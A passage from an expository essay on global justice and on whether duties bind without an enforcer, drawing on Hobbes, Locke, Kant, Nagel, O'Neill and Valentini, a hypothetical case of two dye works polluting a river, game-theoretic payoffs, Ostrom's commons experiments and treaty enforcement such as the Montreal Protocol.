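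Ronzoni and Valentini next reply that Meckled-Garcia's requirement would excuse states as well. Governments compete for capital by lowering taxes, and the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly events abroad can damage a country's ability to look after its own people. If duties of justice apply only to agents fully able to carry them out, many states have no such duties even to their own citizens, and hardly anything in the world is unjust.

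Meckled-Garcia could answer that agents must do as much as they can. A state that cannot tax mobile capital can still tax land and run schools. But then the same should hold for international bodies, which also have some power over trade and finance. This leads towards Ronzoni and Valentini's own position, that the principles that apply beyond the state are fairly demanding, though weaker than those that apply within it.

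They also argue that people have obligations to help create necessary institutions that are missing. Suppose a valley floods every spring and no household can stop the water alone. None of the households has a duty to keep the valley dry, but each may have a duty to help set up a body that could build a dyke. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls likewise recognised a natural duty to "further just arrangements not yet established", and Kant thought people had a duty to leave the state of nature and form a state. Meckled-Garcia discussed natural duties of this kind in a 2017 paper.

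This is probably the best of the cosmopolitan replies, because it gives actual people something they can do now. But it is rather vague, and Ronzoni and Valentini admit that these obligations may be imprecise and leave open whether they are specific enough to be duties of justice. A household that offers its labour for the dyke still needs to know how much to give, and whether it may stop if nobody else helps. The reply also works only if the new institution would be worth having. Anyone who agrees with Rawls that a world government would be a despotism has no duty to build one, though they might still have a duty to support a narrower body that limits tax competition.

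Another option is to give the task to existing states. Ypi (2008) defends both cosmopolitanism and the state, and tries to reconcile them on who should act as well as on which principles are correct. An advantage of using states is that they can already tax and spend, but each answers mainly to its own citizens, who may not want to pay for global equality.

### Do strong claims require a world state?

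Most cosmopolitans deny that their moral views commit them to a world government. They say that all human beings can matter equally in a world of separate states, or in one where several layers of institutions share power. In *Why strong moral cosmopolitanism requires a world-state*, Dufek (2013) argues that this is plausible only if the moral claims are weak.

A weak claim might be that nobody should harm or exploit people in other countries. Governments could largely satisfy it by following existing rules more strictly, for instance by ending protectionist measures against poorer countries, so it gives little reason to transform the international order. Thomas Pogge tries to draw more radical conclusions from the duty not to harm. He argues that rich countries uphold a global economic order that foreseeably keeps people poor, so they owe the victims compensation. Dufek replies that poverty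 also has domestic causes, which makes it hard to assign responsibility in general. He adds that Pogge uses the full set of international human rights to decide what counts as harm, so his starting point is less modest than it looks.

Strong claims, such as a demand for equal opportunity worldwide, have the opposite problem. Brian Barry wanted to tax rich people everywhere to help the poor. States would collect the money, and outsiders would closely supervise how it was spent. If a country's rulers violated the principles of justice, others might remove them and place the country under international trusteeship. Barry thought this would not require an international corps of tax collectors, because states would gain enough to comply. Dufek finds this hard to believe, since modern states need large administrations to collect taxes, and even the European Union had no shared tax system.

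He also uses Avery Kolers's example of two self-governing communities, one of libertarians who treat private property as inviolable and one of communists who reject it. Each has freely chosen its own rules, but neither meets the egalitarian standard, and the gap in wealth between them is likely to grow. Someone who wants both local self-government and global equality has to decide which should give way. If self-government gives way, a higher body must have the final say and the means to enforce it.

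Simon Caney hoped to avoid this result by dividing the powers of a sovereign state. He proposed democratic global institutions, international courts and a volunteer force, with no single body supreme over all matters. But he also wanted global institutions to be able to impose sanctions, levy fines and punish wrongdoers. Dufek doubts they could do this to powerful and unwilling states without becoming what is in effect a world state. He concludes that egalitarian cosmopolitans must either accept a central world authority or demand less.

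Dufek and Meckled-Garcia both connect demanding principles with a central authority, but for different reasons. Meckled-Garcia thinks that without an authority to assign the duties, there is no genuine principle of distributive justice. Dufek's argument is about what it would take to achieve the goals. A cosmopolitan could accept all of Dufek's claims about enforcement and still hold that states already have the duties and are failing to carry them out.

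Dufek treats support for the full set of international human rights as a sign of a strong position, so his argument would apply to a long list of human rights as well as to global equality, but it is less convincing for human rights. Ronzoni and Valentini point out that people in the member states of the Council of Europe can turn to the European Court of Human Rights for ultimate protection against violations. The court has authority over their governments even though there is no Europe-wide state to back it. Dufek could reply that this system took a long time to build, even among constitutional democracies, and that a court judging complaints about prisons and newspapers needs far less power than an institution that redistributes the world's income. Both points are fair, but the court can still give binding judgments on a long list of rights without its own police force. It depends on governments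 to carry out its rulings, so it works best where they already accept most of the rights it protects.

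## Does a duty still bind when others may break it unpunished?

The European Court of Human Rights can at least tell a government that it has broken the rules. Where there is no such court, an actor that keeps a duty may see its rivals benefit from breaking it. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether the actor must still keep the duty.

Suppose two dye works, Alder and Birch, face each other across a slow river, and no state governs either bank. Both pour waste containing arsenic and salt into the water. The arsenic is slowly killing villagers who drink from the river downstream. The salt harms nobody's health, but it spoils the water for dyeing, so both firms want it gone.

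A filter that removes one firm's arsenic costs £10,000 a year and brings the firm nothing. Removing the salt costs more but can raise profits. Each firm now makes a profit of £60,000 a year. If both removed their salt, each would make £80,000. If only one did, it would bear the cost and lose orders to the other, so its profit would fall to £40,000 while its rival's rose to £100,000. Alder therefore earns more by leaving its salt in the river whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch.

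### Who has to go first?

Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) begins with people who have no common power over them. They are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. They want the same things, and each has reason to strike first in case the others do. In this condition everyone has a right to do whatever he judges necessary to stay alive. Hobbes calls it war even when nobody is fighting, because there is no assurance that fighting won't start.

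Hobbes's laws of nature are rules that reason works out for preserving one's life. They require people to seek peace as far as they can hope for it, to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and to keep their covenants, which are agreements in which at least one side is trusted to perform later. These laws always oblige *in foro interno*, in conscience, so everyone must want them to take effect and sincerely try to bring that about. They oblige *in foro externo*, in conduct, only where people have enough security that others will observe them too. A man who kept all his promises where nobody else did would make himself prey to others, which would defeat the laws' purpose of preserving his life. By the same reasoning, a man who has that security and still breaks the laws is choosing war.

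Hobbes is lenient towards whoever has to perform first. If two people with no common power over them agree to do things for each other later, "any reasonable suspicion" voids the agreement, because the one who goes first "does but betray himself to his enemy". But the suspicion has to rest on something that arose after the agreement, since a fear that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

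Hobbes argues that once one side has performed its part of a covenant, the other must do the same, even with no state to force him. He defends this against "the fool", who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever that pays. Nobody can survive a state of war alone, so everyone needs allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat his allies can keep them only if they misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Even if he cheats and prospers, his choice was foolish because its success depended on luck.

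Suppose Alder and Birch agree to remove their salt, with Alder going first. If Alder then learns that Birch has sold the land set aside for its treatment plant, Alder may stop. If Alder has already built its own plant, Birch must build one too.

Hobbes excuses people only from acts that would bring their "certain ruin", and a firm whose profit falls from £60,000 to £40,000 is worse off but not ruined. However, he lets everyone in the state of nature judge whether their own fears are justified, so Alder could call any loss a threat to its survival and nobody could overrule it. Hobbes thought rulers coped better than individuals without a common power, because kings face each other like gladiators but their subjects can work and trade behind the forts. An actor that can protect itself while keeping a rule has less excuse for breaking it.

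The villagers are a harder case for Hobbes. He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, and neither firm has made one with them. He does sum up his laws of nature as not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself, and the firms could safely spare people who threaten nobody. But his reason for obeying those laws is that people who make war on peaceful neighbours bring violence on themselves, and that reason does not apply if the villagers are too ill to fight back.

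*The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* disputes the popular reading of Hobbes, in which a person's duty is no more than his own interest, calmly understood, and finds a stricter theory of duty, closer to Kant's. Hobbes's writing gives both readings some support. He says that the laws of nature are properly only theorems about self-preservation, but that they are laws in the full sense if we consider them as God's commands. If God commands the firms to spare the villagers, they must do so whether or not the villagers are dangerous.

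### Who may punish the poisoner?

In John Locke's view, the villagers have a claim even if they are weak and have no agreement. He held in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the law of nature forbids people to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions, except to punish an offender. He also held that promises bind without a state. If a Swiss and an Indian make a bargain in the forests of America, both must keep it, because people owe each other good faith as human beings and not as fellow citizens.

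Locke thought the law of nature would be pointless if nobody could enforce it. In the state of nature nobody has authority over anyone else, so if one person may enforce the law, everyone may. He expected readers to find this strange, so he pointed out that states punish foreigners for crimes committed on their territory. The foreigner never agreed to the state's laws, so Locke thought the state must be using a right to punish that every person has by nature.

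Locke's view permits Birch to punish Alder for the arsenic, but Locke himself recognised that people favour themselves and their friends, and that anger makes them punish too harshly. Birch would be glad to find arsenic in Alder's waste, would probably set a fine that cost Alder its best customers, and might overlook its own outfall. Alder would treat the fine as an attack and retaliate. The villagers, who have the best reason to punish both firms, have the least power to do so.

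Locke concluded that people should set up a government with settled laws, an impartial judge and the power to carry out sentences. He did not conclude that Alder's duty lapses in the meantime, and if Birch also poisons the river, both have broken their duty.

In *Cosmopolitan Justice and Rightful Enforceability*, Valentini calls an entitlement rightfully enforceable if someone could enforce it without doing wrong, whether or not anybody is willing to. In her example, Alfred buys an antique clock and Bill, the shop manager, pretends not to remember the sale. The police would do no wrong by making Bill hand it over. Alfred's entitlement would be the same even if all the police were on strike and he could not get the clock.

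She contrasts this with two duties that nobody may enforce. Janice gives up a party to comfort Mary, a loyal friend whose boyfriend has left her. Mary may even have a right to this, but forcing Janice would be absurd, because friendship has to be spontaneous. Bob gives five hundred dollars to John, who lost everything he owned gambling in Las Vegas. Bob may have a duty of charity, but John has no right to the money.

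The villagers' claim resembles Alfred's. They could rightly use force to stop the arsenic, and lacking the means to do so does not weaken their claim. But Valentini's definition does not specify who should enforce the claim, so Locke's worry about making Birch the enforcer remains.

### When honest people disagree

Immanuel Kant thought the problem would remain even without bias. In the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that people without a public authority would wrong each other even if they were all good-natured, because each would have as much right as the others to do what seemed right to him. Suppose the river can carry a certain amount of salt without harm. Alder claims half of it because there are two firms, and Birch claims two-thirds because it employs twice as many people. Both are sincere, but neither can bind the other just by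 announcing an answer.

Kant therefore called rights to external things, such as land or a share of the river, provisional until a public authority can define and secure them. The holder of a provisional right may defend it, but holds it in expectation of a common law. Until then, nobody has to leave another's possessions alone without assurance that the other will do the same. People who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to come under public law, and each may compel the others to join. Hobbes would have the firms do this for safety. Kant's reason applies even if both feel perfectly safe, because without public law the stronger firm decides what belongs to the other.

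A villager's right to his own body is different from his right to a share of the river. Kant thought that every human being is born with a right to freedom and doesn't have to acquire it, so poisoning someone wrongs him even before any court exists. Kant's interpreters disagree about how much this right depends on public law to define its limits.

Kant thought that states, too, ought to leave their lawless condition, but that no state may force another to submit to a common authority. He feared a universal despotism, and he argued that a state already has a lawful constitution at home, which individuals in the state of nature do not. He settled for a league that states join freely and can leave. Their rights against each other therefore remain provisional, and lasting peace is a goal they can only approach. If Alder and Birch were states, Alder could propose a river court but would have no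 right to invade Birch to set one up.

Kant thought some conduct between states was wrong even during war. *Perpetual Peace* forbids states at war to use assassins and poisoners, because doing so would destroy the trust that a later peace requires. The ban still applies to a state that is under attack and that nobody can punish.

Valentini similarly separates what people may enforce at once from what they must first settle together. She thinks that anyone committed to equal respect must accept some fundamental rights, including life, free movement, access to basic material resources and equal treatment before the law. Beyond these rights, such people still disagree. Some would leave distribution to the market, while others would give most to the neediest or divide things equally. Imposing one of these views on people who reasonably reject it would fail to respect them as equals, so people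 need a fair, broadly democratic procedure to choose between the views.

Valentini tests this with an imaginary world in which only a dictatorship of the enlightened could bring about global equality. Someone who cared only about the distribution would have to support that dictatorship. On Valentini's view, a well-meaning engineer with a private army could rightly stop the arsenic in the river, but he could not rightly impose his own division of the cost of removing the salt, however clever it was. The firms still cannot leave that division undecided. As she points out, every state of affairs already distributes benefits in some way, so whoever has power will decide the distribution if people do not.

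### What needs a sovereign, and what does not

Nagel (2015), in *El problema de la justicia global*, a Spanish translation of a 2005 article, argues that Hobbes was right about the need for assurance even if people are not selfish. Just institutions depend on large numbers of people coordinating over a long time. Someone who wants to live on fair terms with others cannot create such institutions alone, and needs to know that her efforts will be part of a system that works. Nagel thinks a large population can get this assurance only from a legal system in which a central authority sets the rules and has a monopoly of force to back them. This is true even where most people share the same ideal of justice, because they still need common terms and a few defectors can wreck the system. Without a sovereign, people who love justice can do little except stand ready to support just institutions if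 these become possible.

Nagel argues that a state also creates some duties that did not exist before. It makes laws in its members' name and expects them to obey, so they can demand a justification for arbitrary inequalities in the system they uphold. Foreigners kept out by an immigration law cannot demand the same justification, because nobody asks them to accept the law as their own. Nagel finds it hard to choose between this view and cosmopolitanism, but thinks this view is probably correct. It implies that if Alder's workers earn half as much as Birch's, the gap is not yet an injustice between them.

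Other duties need no sovereign. Nagel holds that basic rights against violence, slavery and coercion, and the duty to rescue people in immediate danger, apply between all human beings. They depend only on our ability to put ourselves in another person's place. We can avoid violating people's rights without institutions, but we need institutions to rescue people on a large scale or protect them from violations by others.

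*Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* traces the difference to the standard each duty uses. Humanitarian duties are about meeting basic needs, so their standard is a threshold, whereas egalitarian duties depend on how much one citizen has compared with another. A villager with arsenic poisoning is below the threshold, however rich or poor the owners of the dye works are.

Nagel thinks humanitarian duties are usually light compared with the interests they protect, but can be very demanding in a particular case. For example, you may not kill an innocent person to save your own life. Hobbes would not have asked that much of anyone in the state of nature. If Nagel is right, Alder may not poison the villagers to save £10,000, or even to stay in business.

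Nagel's claim about justice has met more resistance than his claim about humanity. *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* turns his thesis, that there is no justice outside the state, into a question. *Justice, authority, and the world order* accepts for the sake of argument that justice arises only where someone asserts or exercises political authority, but argues that institutions such as the World Trade Organization now have the right kind of authority. Nagel denies this because such bodies have no sovereign power over states and their members.

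Nagel makes his claim about assurance for large populations, and this matters more for the river. Two firms that can see each other's outfalls may need much less than a sovereign to rely on each other, even if millions of strangers would need one.

### Who owes the duty?

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill starts with obligations and asks whom a right-holder can hold responsible for meeting them. *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) contrasts rights not to suffer certain wrongs with rights to goods and services. Everyone has a duty not to poison others, so villagers who are poisoned have a claim against the person or firm that breached it, even if no court exists to hear the claim. But if people have a right to clean water and nobody is assigned to supply it, those who go thirsty cannot identify who has failed them. O'Neill doubts that they have such a right until institutions assign the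 duty to someone.

Suppose a firm that closed thirty years ago left arsenic in the riverbed, so the villagers now need a well. Alder and Birch did not cause this part of the problem. Either firm could pay for the well, and so could any of a dozen nearby towns, but each can say that it is somebody else's job.

They may all have a duty to help, but it is unclear how much each one owes if the others refuse, as with the households that needed a dyke. The duty not to add more arsenic is not divided into shares, so it remains just as definite if others refuse.

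A separate difficulty is that the villagers may be unable to prove which firm is responsible if both deny that the arsenic is theirs. Each firm still knows what it puts in the river, so each knows its own duty.

### The arsenic and the salt

Whether Birch's breach releases Alder depends largely on whom Alder owes the duty to. If the firms promised each other to remove their salt and Birch breaks its promise, Birch has little ground to complain if Alder stops too. But the villagers have broken no promise, so Birch's breach gives Alder no reason to stop protecting them. Similarly, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one state can entitle others to suspend a treaty, but not the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people.

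The duty not to do grave harm therefore still binds an actor when others breach it, even if keeping it means losing business. Alder has to fit the arsenic filter whether or not Birch does. If Alder cannot afford the filter, it has to stop using arsenic or stop dyeing cloth.

Alder could object that its filter will save nobody, because if its prices rise, its customers will move to Birch, which will dye more cloth and release more arsenic. Such a prediction is sometimes correct, and anyone who judges acts only by their results would then have to excuse Alder. But most people think we have a special responsibility for the harm that we ourselves cause. A hired killer is not excused because someone else would have taken the job. Even for those who judge only by results, the objection holds only if nearly all the lost trade goes to Birch and does as much damage there. Alder also saves £10,000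 by relying on this estimate, so it is judging its own case, which Locke warned against.

The duty is less clear when the harm is only a risk. Suppose each firm keeps its arsenic in a pond behind an earth dam. A thicker dam would cut the yearly chance of a disastrous leak from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but would be expensive. A firm that lets its dam crumble shows the same disregard for the villagers as one that dumps arsenic. But reasonable people can disagree about how thick a sound dam should be, and here it seems fair for Alder to ask what Birch will spend. The unconditional duty sets a minimum, and without an authority the firms may disagree about exactly where that minimum lies.

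The duty to remove the salt is conditional on assurance, because its purpose is a benefit that the two firms produce together. How much assurance Alder needs depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose Alder would never cheat on an agreement, so it can either join one and remove its salt or decline and leave both firms at £60,000. Let *p* be the probability that Birch will keep its side. In thousands of pounds, joining brings Alder on average

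80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*,

which is more than 60 if *p* is greater than one half. If Alder were willing to cheat, it would join and leave its salt in the river, which would bring it 100*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 + 40*p*. That is always 20 more than it would get by complying, however trustworthy Birch is. So assurance is enough for actors that want to comply if others do, such as Rawls's peoples. Actors that are out for whatever they can get also need enforcement, or some other reason to expect that cheating will cost them.

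Alder still has obligations under a conditional duty. It cannot insist on being certain that Birch will comply, and a rumour that Birch won't is not enough to release Alder from its promise. If Birch has already removed its salt, Alder can no longer use doubt about Birch as an excuse.

But if the firms had only this conditional duty, each could wait for the other indefinitely and neither would have done anything wrong. They also need a duty to build assurance. Hobbes includes one in the sincere effort for peace that he requires even of people who are not yet safe enough to keep the other laws of nature. He adds that parties to a dispute must submit it to an arbitrator, since nobody is fit to judge his own case. Kant makes it a duty to enter a civil condition. Nagel accepts a modest version of this duty. He thinks people must help create peace and a legal order with whatever community offers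 to do so, but do not owe this to all humanity.

For Alder, this could mean proposing terms, letting Birch's chemist test Alder's waste and agreeing on an arbitrator before there is a dispute. These steps cost far less than a treatment plant, and Alder loses little if Birch does not respond, so distrust of Birch is a poor reason not to take them. Alder does not have to reveal its dye recipes or keep writing to a rival that returns its letters unopened. It is at least obvious who has to make the effort when there are only two firms, but O'Neill's problem returns with two hundred, because each could wait for another to call the first meeting.

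If Birch refuses every offer, Alder may leave its salt in the river, but it still has to filter out its arsenic.

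## What can take the place of an enforcer, and how well does it work?

Alder cannot force Birch to accept an arbitrator, but Birch might still remove its salt from the river if it expected to lose more by leaving it there. Even without a common authority, when an actor breaks a duty, a rival may retaliate later, partners may stop trusting it, or a group may exclude it. How much of this pressure is needed depends on why the actor would break the duty.

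### Fear and temptation

Suppose two countries agree to withdraw their troops from a shared border, and neither wants the other's land. If both withdraw, each gets a payoff of 4, because it is safe and saves the cost of a garrison. A country that keeps its troops there gets 3 whatever its neighbour does, because it is safe but has to pay for them. A country that withdraws alone gets 0, because it has no defence against its neighbour's troops.

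This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to comply as long as the other does. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour will withdraw, withdrawing has an average payoff of 4*p* and staying has a payoff of 3, so withdrawing is worthwhile when *p* is at least 0.75. Two peaceful countries can therefore keep their garrisons for decades because each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will stay. They don't need a threat of punishment to withdraw. An honest observer with no power of enforcement might solve the problem by telling each country what the other was doing, so that they could withdraw in step.

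Now suppose the same countries share a fishery and agree to limit their catch. If both keep to the limit, each gets 3, and if both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by overfishing whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other complies and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance does not solve it, because being certain that the other will comply raises the gain from overfishing from 1 to 2.

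A firm willing to break its promise faced a prisoner's dilemma over the salt in the river, while a firm that would keep its promise faced an assurance problem. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two problems apart, because a country may keep troops at its border out of either fear or greed. If they mistake fear for greed and threaten the country, they give it another reason to stay armed.

### When the same parties meet again

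The fishing countries will meet again next season, so a country that breaches the limit now may be worse off later. Let T be what a country gets by breaching alone, R what each gets when both comply, and P what each gets when both breach. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a country gives to next season's result compared with this season's. This weight is low if the government is impatient or the fishery may soon close. Let q be the probability that the other country detects a breach. Suppose each country keeps to the limit until it detects a breach, after which both overfish in every later season.

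A country that cheats once gains T − R this season. With probability *q* the other finds out, and the cheat then gets P instead of R in every later season. The loss is δ(R − P) for next season, δ²(R − P) for the season after, and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Compliance pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

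δ*q*(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

In the fishery, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. If detection is certain, δ must be at least 0.5. If a breach has only a one in four chance of being detected, δ must be at least 0.8. If a lone cheater would gain 50 instead of 5, δ must be at least about 0.96, even with certain detection. For a government that cares about every future season as much as this one but knows that any season may be the last, δ is the chance that there will be another season. The three thresholds then correspond to an expected 2, 5 and roughly 25 seasons in all.

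The case with T = 50 resembles a surprise attack, or a race between AI developers in which the winner can shut out the rest. The formula may even overstate how well the threat of retaliation works in such cases, because it assumes that the victim can still retaliate next season, and a large enough breach may prevent that.

A fixed end date also weakens the arrangement. If both countries know that the agreement expires in ten years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth. Since both will cheat then, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement without a fixed end avoids this problem.

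Permanent punishment is also risky when the parties can make mistakes. One country may have a poor catch because the water is cold, and take it as proof that the other cheated. If the chance of such a false alarm is one in twenty each season, cooperation will last twenty seasons on average and then end even though nobody cheated. The countries could instead agree to punish cheating by overfishing for a single season and then returning to the limit. But with these numbers one season is not enough, because the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 a year later. Two seasons would be enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of about 0.62 or more. Temporary punishment therefore makes the agreement better able to survive mistakes, but it requires more patient members.

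Repetition also makes compliance possible but not certain. If each country expects the other to overfish every season, both will, and neither can do better by complying alone. A fairly patient country therefore faces an assurance problem again, though an easier one. Suppose δ is 0.8, every breach is detected, and a country is unsure whether its neighbour will cooperate for as long as the country itself does or overfish regardless. If the neighbour is cooperative, starting with compliance brings 6 more over the life of the agreement than starting with overfishing. If not, it brings 1 less in the first season, after which both overfish. Complying first is therefore worth the risk if there is at least one chance in seven that the neighbour is cooperative.

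None of this helps prisoners. If one state tortures and others respond by torturing their own prisoners, the first state loses nothing. For that state R equals P, so no amount of patience will satisfy the formula. The lawyer Oona Hathaway, in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), puts the cost of such retaliation at "low to nonexistent". She notes that even Louis Henkin, whom defenders of international law often cite, conceded that the forces behind compliance with other law do not apply equally to human rights. Retaliation in kind would be wrong as well as useless, as it would be if Birch answered Alder's arsenic by poisoning more villagers.

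### What people do in the laboratory

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this with groups of eight people who shared an imaginary resource and had no outside authority to protect it. In each round, each member divided some tokens between two markets. The first paid 5 cents a token. The second stood for the shared resource, something like a fishery, and paid 23 − 0.25X cents a token, where X was the total number of tokens the group put in, so each token earned less as the group put in more.

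The group did best with 36 tokens in the second market, where each token then earned 14 cents. But a member who had put in four tokens could gain nearly 13 cents by adding a fifth, compared with 5 cents from putting it in the first market. The other seven members would lose a total of 8 cents. If everyone reasons this way, the group puts 64 tokens in the second market, where each token earns 7 cents, and gets only 39 per cent of the extra income that the resource could provide.

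The experimenters then varied whether members could talk face to face and whether they could pay a small fee to impose a larger fine on another member. Agreements made while talking were not binding, because members went back to their terminals and decided in private. The average results for groups with 25 tokens per person were as follows.

| What the group could do | Share of the possible gain | Share after fees and fines |
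|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, and decide against fines | 56% | 56% |

Groups whose members could neither talk to nor fine each other did even worse than self-interested people would be expected to do. A single conversation more than doubled the gain, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. Fines without conversation reduced overuse a little, but groups spent more on fees and fines than they gained from the reduction. They ended up worse off than groups that could neither talk nor fine, partly because some members took revenge on those who had fined them. Groups that agreed on a plan and chose their own fines achieved nearly all the possible gain, and their members broke the agreement only 4 per cent of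 the time.

Later work mostly supports this finding. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a computerised experiment in which players collected tokens on a shared screen, and communication again did more than penalties. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, reads the original studies as suggesting that communication may be enough for users to manage a shared resource efficiently without an outside regulator. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, cites large field studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world as a challenge to the presumption that governments always protect such resources better than users do.

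The experiments count against Hobbes's claim in its general form, but they still relied on some outside enforcement. When one member fined another, the experimenters' computer deducted the money and the offender could not refuse to pay, whereas a state can refuse. The groups that chose fines may also have contained more people who were willing to cooperate anyway, so the gap between 90 and 56 per cent probably overstates the effect of the fines.

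Cooperation also depended on how tempting it was to cheat. Among groups that could talk repeatedly, those with 10 tokens per person, whose members could do less damage by cheating, achieved almost all of the possible gain, compared with 73 per cent for those with 25. In both cases, only a few dollars were at stake. The eight people in a group could also see one another's faces and answered only for themselves, whereas a minister who makes a promise at a summit may lose the next election to someone who never made it.

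Cooperation also depends on what people know about one another's conduct. According to *Role of Information in Governing* (2013), most participants in such experiments are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they see others doing so. When they could talk but had little information about one another's conduct, they found it harder to develop effective rules. When they could not talk, performance fell faster in the groups with less information. But more information also led people to use up the resource faster in the first round. A conditional cooperator who sees a neighbour grabbing tokens has a reason to do the same, so transparency helps most once people have agreed on how to use the information.

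### Reputation

A government that breaks its fishing agreement may also lose agreements with countries that never fished in that sea. Hobbes relied on this threat in his reply to the fool, who needs allies and cannot count on them to misjudge him. In the formula, each additional partner that would end its agreement adds another R − P to the loss. If δ is 0.8, a single fishing partner cannot deter a country that would get 50 by cheating, but six such partners can if all six find out.

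How well reputation works depends on what others learn and whether they care. A company that buys a country's copper wants to know whether shipments will arrive on time, and it can't judge that from the state of the country's prisons. A buyer who dislikes torture may still find the seller reliable. A bad reputation doesn't always hurt, either, since a government that frightens its neighbours may be happy to be known as ruthless.

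A good reputation can also protect an actor for some time after it starts breaking its duties, because others are slow to believe a first report against it. This lowers *q* for the actors whose promises people rely on most.

### Outcasting by rule

Instead of leaving each partner to judge an offender's reputation for itself, the members of a treaty can agree beforehand who will withhold what from an offender. Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that international law enforces its rules mainly this way, and that people who see no enforcement there miss it because they expect police. Their historical example is medieval Iceland, which had an assembly and law but no king. The law stopped protecting an outlaw and left it to other Icelanders to shun him, though anyone could also attack him without punishment.

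The World Trade Organization does something similar with tariffs. If one member complains that another has broken the trade rules, a dispute body decides whether it has. If the offender does not comply with the ruling, the injured member may withdraw trade benefits up to an amount the organisation approves. The organisation officially decides whether a breach has occurred, a function Hart considered very important, but the members impose the penalty themselves.

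Hathaway and Shapiro classify these arrangements by five features: whether members must join in the punishment or may choose to, whether a body must rule first, whether the penalty is of the same kind as the breach, whether it must be proportionate, and whether members that suffered no injury take part. They found real examples of eight of the thirty-two possible combinations. A treaty can require everyone to take part where punishing is burdensome. It can require a ruling first and limit the penalty where punishing is too attractive, for example because a government would welcome an excuse for new tariffs.

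Countries not directly affected by a violation may have to join the sanctions against it, as they did with Libya. Libya was suspected of bombing two airliners, one over Lockerbie in Scotland and one over Niger. Hathaway and Shapiro think that an embargo by the few countries directly affected would have put little pressure on it. In 1992 the Security Council required all UN members to impose sanctions, and Libya eventually handed over the suspects for trial. By contrast, the arms embargo on South Africa under apartheid began in 1963 as a voluntary measure and became mandatory only in 1977.

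States can also partly fill the gap that reciprocity leaves by retaliating in a different area from the violation. For example, a state can impose tariffs on a country that tortures prisoners, since responding with torture would make no sense. Someone must then decide how large the penalty should be, because there is no natural way to measure torture against lost trade.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has limits. It requires an offender with something to lose. Burma under its junta had cut itself off so thoroughly that other states had few benefits left to withdraw. Breaches also have to be detected, which has long been a problem for the rules against discharging oil at sea because it is difficult to trace a slick to a ship. Finally, each penalty suspends some of the cooperation it is supposed to protect, so too many penalties can make the whole arrangement collapse.

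The most serious limit is that a weak state may hurt itself by punishing a powerful one. Antigua won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend $21 million a year in intellectual property obligations. When Hathaway and Shapiro wrote, Antigua had not used this right. The United States supplied 58 per cent of its imports and provided for its security, so Antigua would probably have hurt itself more. The formula leaves out this difference because it assumes that the victim loses nothing extra by punishing.

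Hathaway and Shapiro blame the states, not the law, when states do not impose a penalty they have agreed on. This is fair, but each state, like the forty factory owners, would rather leave the punishing to others. Requiring every member to punish creates a second duty, which also has no enforcer. The requirement helps most where punishing does little harm to the punisher, or where members already trust one another to join in.

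*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, asks instead whether the theory is limited by its assumption that sovereignty is still the foundation of international law. States can exclude another state from a treaty because the members of treaties are states. They have less to withhold from an armed group or a company that never belonged to the treaty, unless they act through the state where it operates.

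### Making it costly to stay out

Outcasting a member does nothing about countries that never join. This was a serious problem for the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer protects everyone, so a country could stay out and still benefit when others gave up CFCs. It might even attract factories that left member countries.

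The Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions to enforce its rules. As Hathaway and Shapiro explain, members may trade the controlled substances only with other members, and a member that violates the protocol can also lose its trading rights. The treaty ties a private benefit, access to trade, to a public good, the ozone layer. A country outside the treaty still benefits from the ozone layer, but it cannot buy refrigerants from members or sell to them.

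In the fishery example, suppose that a country that breaches while the other complies also loses trade worth 3. Its payoff from breaching alone falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets if both comply. Each country now prefers to comply if the other does, so the trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. With the other payoffs unchanged, if the other country complies with probability *p*, complying brings 3*p* on average and breaching brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so complying is better when *p* is above one half. With many countries, the threshold depends on how many take part in the ban, since a ban by three small members costs an outsider almost nothing, while one by most of the world's buyers is hard to ignore.

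Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out nearly all production of CFCs for ordinary uses. It is hard to tell how much the trade measures contributed to this, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out and so leaves little evidence. Chemical companies also developed substitutes at a reasonable cost, a fund paid for much of the change in poorer countries, and the governments that joined wanted to protect their own people from skin cancer. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as oil, the loss of trade in refrigerants might not have been enough.

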